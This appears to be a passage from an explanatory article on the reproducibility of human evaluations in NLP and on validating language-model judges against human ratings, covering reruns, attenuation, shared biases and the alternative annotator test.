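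A repeated evaluation can also produce similar scores but a different conclusion. In one rerun of Lin and colleagues' study, which used three judges, fluency scores for summaries of the customer service agent's side had a correlation of −0.73 with the originals, even though CV* averaged about 10. The lab that did the other rerun could not confirm that the proposed method improved fluency or reduced repetition.

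To separate the effects of panel size, response options and rating format, researchers would need to change one at a time on the same outputs. There may not be many more reruns, as Belz and colleagues expect 2025 to be the last ReproNLP. *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility* (Thomson, Reiter and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of researchers. Of the 108 who had run a human evaluation in the previous five years, 36 had tried to repeat one. (The paper's text gives this share as two thirds, but its charts show one third.) The most common problem for those 36 was getting full details of the design.

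*Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text* (2026) reports something close to a repeated evaluation. After a first round of crowd ratings of translations and simplified or summarised texts, the researchers ran a second with new participants and fewer questions, using four pairs of opposite adjectives for each type of text. After some filtering, the two rounds had a rank correlation of about 0.8. The researchers could not tell whether the remaining difference came from the shorter questionnaire or the new participants.

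### Scores near the bottom of the scale

The highest CV* in the collection, 149.72, is for a task in which two people counted repetitions in computer-written texts. For one system, the original count was 0 and the new count was 13, which gives a CV* of 199.40. Counts of 0 and 9, or 0 and 1, give the same CV*, because the difference between two scores is exactly twice their mean whenever one of them is zero. For the system with the most repetitions, the counts were 79 and 156, and CV* was 65.34. Even so, r was 0.99 and 11 of 15 pairs kept their order.

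CV* divides by the mean, so the same difference between runs produces a larger value when scores are low. If judges find errors in 2% of a model's answers in one run and 4% in another, CV* is 66.5. If the team instead reports the share of correct answers from the same judgments, the scores are 98% and 96%, and CV* is 2.1.

This may partly explain why counting tasks have reproduced poorly. In a second experiment by Puduppully and Lapata, the same judges counted, on the same form, how many facts in a text the match data supported and how many it contradicted. CV* averaged 11.88 for supported facts, which were common, and 84.78 for contradicted facts, which were rare.

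The low mean is only part of the explanation. Between the original evaluation and the first rerun, the average counts changed by about 0.7 for supported facts and about 1.2 for contradicted facts, so the judgments of contradicted facts were less stable even before dividing by the mean. For human-written reports, the average count of contradicted facts rose from 0.07 to 1.53. Judges may have disagreed about what counts as a fact, since Belz and Thomson note that people working with the same basketball data had to be told which expressions to treat as numbers.

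The direction of the scale does not fully explain the poor CV* for August and colleagues' result either. If the stricter count is reversed to give the share of definitions without an agreed error, CV* falls from 58.71 to 42.7, which is still poor. The systems' ranking also still differs between the original evaluation and the repeat.

### Using language models to break ties

When an evaluation is rerun twice, and one rerun agrees with the original while the other contradicts it, the scores alone don't show which rerun is unusual. In *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, Huidrom and Belz (2025) tried to settle three such conflicts by using language models as judges. They gave the models the instructions written for people and used as many models per item as there had been human judges. They compared the three human runs with the results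 from 12 combinations of models.

In all three conflicts, the models' scores mostly agreed with the original scores and those of the rerun that supported them. In one conflict, over meeting summaries from a 2021 study by Feng and colleagues, the nine combinations of models tested correlated with the original scores at 0.89 to 0.97, but with the first rerun's at −0.15 to 0.06. Huidrom and Belz reason that if varied models agree strongly with each other and with two of the human runs, the third run is probably the outlier. Its judges may have been an unusual sample, or someone may have made a coding error. Huidrom and Belz suspect that correlations near zero mean the scores were paired with the wrong items, and that negative correlations could mean someone reversed a sign.

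This argument requires the models' mistakes to be independent of each other and of the original judges' mistakes. If the original judges and the models both rewarded polished prose, their agreement would support the wrong run. The nine combinations were also not independent of each other, because Huidrom and Belz assembled them from only six models.

High correlations can also depend on one easy comparison. In the meeting study, the original judges and all the models gave human-written summaries much higher marks than machine-written ones. When only the six automatic systems are compared, the models' correlations with the original judges fall to between 0.21 and 0.57. The first rerun still looks odd because its judges hardly preferred the human summaries, but the models' marks are much weaker evidence of which automatic system was best.

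Belz and colleagues applied the method to three more conflicts in 2025. For August and colleagues' definitions, the models found agreed errors in 25%, 35% and 85%, in the same order as the original. For a study of two summarisation systems by Gu and colleagues (2022), the original and one rerun ranked the same system higher, while the other rerun put the second system ahead by 0.03 of a rank. The models' ranking matched the original's, but the gap of 0.02 of a rank is very weak evidence for deciding between the results. The models did not resolve the conflict over Reif and colleagues' study. They ordered 10 of the 15 pairs as the original did and 9 as the rerun did, but their scores were closer to the rerun's.

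How close the scores are also depends on which models a team uses as judges. *CARE-MH* (2026), which examines benchmarks for mental health chatbots, reports that newer GPT and Gemini models consistently gave the same responses lower marks than the original automated judges had. The result of a tie-break based on closeness could therefore change when a team updates its judges. The order of the systems is safer in this respect, because it stays the same when the judges become stricter or more lenient towards every system equally.

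### When a result does not repeat

A rerun that contradicts the original result doesn't show that the original was wrong, because the rerun is also a sample. Suppose model A really leads model B by 0.2 on the team's 100 prompts, and judges vary as much as in the earlier calculations. Two panels of three judges would then rank the models in opposite orders about 18% of the time, even if nobody made a mistake. With two panels of twelve, this would happen about 1% of the time. So when systems are close and judges are few, a reversal is weak evidence against either run.

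The score of Reif and colleagues' paraphrasing model fell from 90 to 46, a drop too large to dismiss easily. But both scores could be accurate for the people who gave them. Professionals who had discussed the task with the researchers may have understood "meaning" differently from crowd workers who had only the written instructions. If so, the original finding holds for the trained judges, but it would be a mistake to assume that untrained readers share their view. Someone could test this by giving the practice session to a randomly chosen half of a new panel.

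August and colleagues' question has a right answer, so at least one pair of judges must have misjudged many definitions. More reruns would show which result is typical, but that result could still be wrong if most judges miss the same errors. Specialists could show which result is correct by checking the definitions against reliable sources.

### When a result repeats but measures the wrong thing

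The reruns reused the original questions and outputs, including any faults in them. Yao and colleagues' judges rated "readability", which the instructions explained as correct grammar and clear language. Belz and Thomson point out that this covers three criteria: readability, grammar and clarity. Both reruns ranked the systems in the original order, but the scores don't show which of the three criteria produced that ranking.

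An easy evaluation question can also give more repeatable results than a useful one. In *ReproHum #0744-02*, one of the reruns of Hosking and Lapata's study, Steen and Markert (2025) found the results highly reproducible but caution that the task may have been much easier than those in comparable studies. The task also tests only whether a paraphrase preserves meaning, not whether it changes the wording, so a program that returned every input question unchanged could win every rerun.

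## Human ratings as the standard for automated judges

The team with models A and B may want to compare new versions every week, which is too often to recruit a panel of people each time. It could prompt a language model to rate the answers instead. To check this automated judge, the team has both people and the language model rate the same sample of answers, then measures how well the two sets of ratings agree. If they agree well, the team lets the automated judge rate everything else.

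Automated judges are now common, but many researchers don't check them against human ratings. Yang and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of papers on open-ended generation used automated judges before 2023, compared with 46% in 2025. Human evaluation fell from 51% of papers in 2020 to 43% in 2025. In 2025, 16% of all papers compared an automated judge's ratings with people's, or about a third of those that used an automated judge. From 2020 to 2025, 433 papers used both people and automated judges, but 179 of these reported no comparison. About three quarters of the 179 could have made one, because they had people and automated judges rate at least one of the same criteria.

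### What a validation inherits

A validation shows that an automated judge can stand in for particular people answering a particular question, so weaknesses in those people's ratings affect what a team can conclude about the judge.

| Weakness in the human ratings | Effect on the validation |
|---|---|
| The question is vague | The two sets of ratings may agree without anyone knowing which property they measure |
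| There are few judges | Random errors lower the agreement, so a good automated judge may look poor |
| The judges can't detect the errors that matter | An automated judge scores well by missing the same errors |
| Some judges copied their verdicts from a chatbot | The team measures how well one language model agrees with another |
| The team dropped items on which people disagreed | Agreement on the easy items that remain overstates agreement on the rest |
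| The paper doesn't describe the judges | Readers can't tell whose judgment the automated judge reproduces |

### How unreliable ratings limit the correlation

The effect of random errors follows from a formula that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the human ratings × reliability of the automated ratings).

The true correlation is the one that would appear if neither side made random errors. Psychologists call the reduction attenuation.

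Suppose an automated judge's score for each answer equals the answer's true quality, while the panel's average equals that quality plus an independent random error. Let V be the variance in quality between answers, and F the variance of the error in the panel's average. The covariance between the two sets of scores is V, so their correlation is V/√(V(V + F)), or √(V/(V + F)), which is the square root of the panel's reliability. If the reliability is 0.5, even a perfect automated judge can reach a correlation of only √0.5, or about 0.71.

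The table applies the formula to judges who each have a reliability of 0.25, as in the earlier example of averaging.

| Judges averaged | Reliability of the average | Correlation for a perfect automated judge | Correlation for one more person of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| 12 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.45 |

An automated judge with a correlation of 0.5 against the average of three people would therefore do better than a fourth person, but still fall well short of perfect. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) makes the same point about essay marking. The true ceiling is higher than the agreement between two human markers, which researchers have often treated as the ceiling, and the gap grows as the markers make more errors. The formula also accurately predicts how well a single person will do. *Interpretable,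 Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) used fluency ratings of second-language speech from 80 raters. The formula predicted a correlation of 0.60 between one rater and the consensus, and the measured correlation was 0.62.

Agreement between people is still a useful comparison when an automated judge seems to do badly. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), an automated judge and a person labelled what happened to a chatbot's claim after a user disagreed with it. Their kappa was only 0.52, but the kappa between two people was little higher, at 0.54. Merging labels that were hard to tell apart raised the automated judge's kappa to 0.67, so the labels caused much of the disagreement.

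Random error in human ratings limits how strongly a model's scores can correlate with them, but it doesn't always explain a low correlation. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.262 between a model's scores and people's average ratings of how safe images looked. Given the reliability of those ratings, the correlation could have been as high as 0.737. Dividing 0.262 by 0.737 gives 0.355, so the model would have matched people poorly even if their ratings had contained no random error.

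In other cases the human ratings are so unreliable that they can hardly test an automated judge. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares automated judges with workers' ratings averaged by occupation. These averages had an estimated reliability of 0.093, which caps any judge's correlation with them at about 0.30. The paper's interval for the reliability estimate corresponds to caps from 0.14 to 0.40. Grouping the ratings into broader families of occupations raised reliability to 0.731 and the cap to about 0.85. The ratings could therefore be used to check how an automated judge ranks broad groups, but not how it ranks single occupations.

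### When people and the automated judge share a bias

The formula assumes that people's errors are unrelated to the automated judge's. If both favour long answers, for example, that shared bias can make their agreement high.

Suppose differences in quality contribute a variance of 1 to the panel's ratings. The panel's preference for longer answers, which is unrelated to quality, adds 3, and random errors add 1. The team tests one automated judge that measures quality perfectly and ignores length, and another that is biased towards length in the same way as the panel.

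| Automated judge | Correlation with the panel | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|
| Measures quality perfectly | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Shares the panel's preference for length | 0.89 | 0.50 |

The team would choose the worse one. Correcting for attenuation wouldn't help, because the panel's reliability of 0.8 partly reflects its preference for length. The same problem limits the use of language models to settle conflicts between repeated evaluations.

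An automated judge can agree with people about as often as they agree with each other and still differ from their most common verdict about a third of the time. In *HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), four people chose the better answer in each of 1,752 pairs. On average, one person matched the most common verdict of the other three 67.0% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B matched it 67.9% of the time when it also saw an answer written by a person. Choosing the best automated method for each type of task raised this to 69.4%, but the researchers chose the methods using the same human verdicts, which inflates the result.

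On open questions such as "Do tomatoes contain MSG?", one rater agreed with the other raters only 59.5% of the time, while a rule that always picked the shorter answer agreed with them 61.6% of the time. People may have good reason to want short answers to such questions, but the rule would pick a short wrong answer over a longer correct one.

### How well automated judges match people

The broadest comparison comes from Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*. They gave 11 language models the items from 20 datasets with human ratings, and used the original instructions as prompts where these were available. GPT-4o had the highest average Spearman correlation with people on graded scales, 0.50. On categories, its average kappa was 0.28, level with Llama 3.1 70B. The averages hide large differences:

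| What people rated | Measure | GPT-4o | One person against the combined ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated recipes | Spearman's ρ | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Factual consistency of summaries (QAGS) | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| News summaries (NewsRoom) | Spearman's ρ | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| English-to-German translations (WMT 2020) | Spearman's ρ | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Replies in conversation (Topical Chat) | Kappa | 0.05 | 0.58 |
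| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES, 350 conversations) | Kappa | −0.22 | 0.32 |

Bavaresco and colleagues call the last column an upper bound, but it describes a single person, and GPT-4o exceeded it on recipes. They attribute the poor results on safety partly to guardrails that stop models from answering. But they replaced invalid answers with random ones, which would pull kappa towards zero but not below it, so refusals can't fully explain the negative value.

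On graded scales, every model matched non-experts more closely than it matched experts. The researchers speculate that non-experts and models may both rely on surface features. All the models also matched people better on human-written text than on machine-written text, although teams comparing language models need to judge machine-written text. Bavaresco and colleagues warn that people and models may agree because they have similar biases, so researchers may need to validate the human ratings too.

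Disagreement between people also affects the results. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, hired professional writers to create conversations and had language models propose the next turn at each point. Five human judges decided whether each proposed turn was a reasonable reply and compared its content and style with the writer's own turn. Their average kappa was 0.33, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the items. The table shows how well automated judges agreed with the human judges' most common score.

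| Agreement among the five judges | Automated judge, five-point scale | Automated judge, yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| Two gave the most common score | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| Three or four gave it | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| All five gave it | 0.63 | 0.93 |

Subasic and colleagues conclude that disagreement between people indicates how difficult an item is. But the most common score is also a less reliable standard when only two people chose it, so even a perfect automated judge would match it less often. Some items that everyone agreed on were probably very easy, because people agreed most about turns that the researchers had picked at random or made by rephrasing the writer's own.

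The same study shows that a validation may not carry over to other material. The researchers trained a statistical model to predict the content ratings from a mixture of automated measures. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.63 with people's ratings on these conversations, but only 0.23 and 0.32 on two other collections. A simpler model did worse on the original conversations, at 0.55, but better on the other two, at 0.49 and 0.54.

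Agreement between automated judges and human ratings also differs by criterion. In 70 papers that people read in full, Yang and colleagues found moderately high median correlations for overall quality, but medians near or below 0.4 for fluency and coherence. They conclude that automated judges struggle with specific properties of language. Unreliable human ratings of fluency and coherence may explain part of the gap, because they would lower the correlations even for a perfect automated judge.

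### The alternative annotator test

A correlation doesn't tell a team whether an automated judge is good enough to replace a person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that gives a yes-or-no answer:

1. At least three people rate the same random sample of items. The researchers advise 50 to 100 items, and at least 30 for the usual version of the test.
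2. The team sets one person's ratings aside. For each item, it measures how close that person and the automated judge each come to the remaining people. With categories, closeness is the share of those people who chose the same category. With scores, it depends on the distance from their scores.
3. The team calculates the share of items on which the automated judge is at least as close as the person, and the share on which the person is at least as close as the automated judge. Ties count towards both.
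4. A t-test checks whether the automated judge's share is significantly greater than the person's share minus a margin, ε. The margin allows for the higher cost of human ratings. The suggested values are 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled workers and 0.1 for crowd workers.
5. The team repeats this for each person and corrects for the number of tests. The automated judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

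Suppose three people rate 100 answers. When the automated judge is compared with each person in turn, the judge is closer to the other two people on 25 answers, the person is closer on 30, and they tie on 45. Ties count for both, so the judge's share is 0.70 and the person's is 0.75. With a margin of 0.2, the judge's share has to be significantly above 0.55, and it passes (p = 0.023 against each person, which is low enough after the correction). With a margin of 0.1, the threshold rises to 0.65 and the judge fails (p = 0.25). The same ratings would therefore justify replacing experts but not crowd workers, because the margin is wider for people who are expensive to hire.

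*LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of law exams, set a stricter standard by using no margin. Its automated judge, an ensemble, won against all three legal experts in a test on 50 answers.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed with at least one type of prompt. But the test assumes that the human judges' combined view is close to the truth. The researchers prove that the ideal automated judge under this test always gives the majority verdict or the average score. If three people all approved a wrong drug dose, an automated judge that rejected it would lose on that item. They therefore recommend using experts where possible and ask teams to report how well the human judges agreed, since weak human judges can make the test easier to pass.

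The test can become easy to pass. Suppose each person's reliability is 0.25 and the scores are normally distributed. A program that gives every answer the same score, the average, would be closer to two people's scores than a third person's score would be on about 60% of answers. With 100 answers and the margin for crowd workers, the program would usually pass, although it can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

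Similarly, in the researchers' own results, people gave summaries 5 out of 5 for consistency 89% of the time. Mistral 7B was the only model that gave 5s about as often, and it passed on that criterion, even though its scores across all four criteria had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare scores more weight in such cases.

In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) developed a successor that corrects for chance and doesn't require the same people to rate every item. They draw three human ratings per item, replace one with the automated judge's rating and calculate Krippendorff's alpha before and after. They repeat this with resampled items, and the judge passes if they can rule out a fall in alpha of more than a tenth of the human disagreement (1 − alpha). With the program that always gives the average score, alpha would fall from 0.25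 to about 0.13. The test allows a fall of only 0.075, so the program would fail.

The researchers ran this test on 20 datasets with 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6. With one standard form of prompt, 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%) passed. Choosing the best of up to five prompting methods for each combination raised this to 47%, though picking the method afterwards gives a model more chances to pass by luck. The task mattered most, with every model passing on the sentiment of restaurant reviews and none on persuasiveness.

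On one set of images with known labels, 9 combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and 8 of them passed Omar and colleagues' test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. Most rating tasks have no such labels. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't detect errors the model shares with people, and they advise using it only when human alpha is at least 0.2.

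A model can also pass against a whole panel of human judges while matching some of them poorly. Four models passed on the safety ratings for 350 chatbot conversations when given their best prompts. When Omar and colleagues repeated the test within 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only Gemma 3 12B passed in all of them. The other three failed among Latinx judges.

### Whether automated judges can replace people

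Supporters point out that automated judges are fast and cheap, don't tire, and apply the same prompt to every item. These advantages matter most when a team often compares versions of a product on items like those in its validation sample. But consistency depends on keeping the same model, and Bavaresco and colleagues note that companies can retrain or withdraw proprietary models at any time. Consistency also doesn't show that the ratings are correct.

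A stronger argument is that the alternative to an automated judge is often a panel of crowd workers. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), agreement between models and human annotators closely followed agreement among the annotators, while crowd workers agreed with the annotators less. The crowd workers saw only texts on which the models had agreed especially well or badly, so the gap may differ on ordinary texts. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) reports a median kappa of only 0.33 between crowd workers and experts. The crowd workers also gave higher marks than either the experts or the models.

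These results are compatible with the finding that models agree more with non-experts than with experts. A model can agree with experts more than crowd workers do, and agree with crowd workers even more.

This argument supports replacing crowd workers on tasks where experts have already provided a sound standard. Researchers still need the experts, because they can only know that a model is "closer to experts" by comparing it with experts' ratings. If the experts rewarded length, a model could get closer to them by rewarding length too. Imamovic and colleagues found that a model labelled evaluative language more accurately than linguists in training and came close to a senior researcher, but they recommend checking models against people for each new task.

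An automated judge's agreement with experts also does not show what users want. The crowd rated empathy higher than the experts did, and its ratings may better reflect how ordinary people would feel.

A team that wants to show that one model is better than another can combine human and automated ratings. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) argues that even high agreement with people doesn't justify using an automated judge's scores directly, and requires a correction based on human ratings. The simplest correction adds the average difference between the human and automated results on a random sample to the automated result for the full set. Suppose an automated judge puts model A ahead by 0.30 on 1,000 prompts. On 50 of these prompts, chosen at random, people put A ahead by 0.12 and the automated judge puts it ahead by 0.32. The correction is 0.12 − 0.32 =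 −0.20, which reduces A's lead on the full set to 0.10. The team should develop the automated judge's prompt on other answers, so that it doesn't fit the prompt to the ratings it will use for the correction.

The same guidance advises against using an automated judge if its squared correlation with human ratings is below 0.2. By the attenuation formula, that squared correlation can't exceed the reliability of the human ratings. The occupational ratings had a reliability of 0.093, so even a perfect automated judge would fall below the threshold. The team would need more reliable human ratings before it could tell whether an automated judge was good.

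The correction removes errors that only the automated judge makes, but not those it shares with people. If the people who rated the 50 prompts favored A for its confident tone, the corrected lead of 0.10 would still include the effect of that preference.
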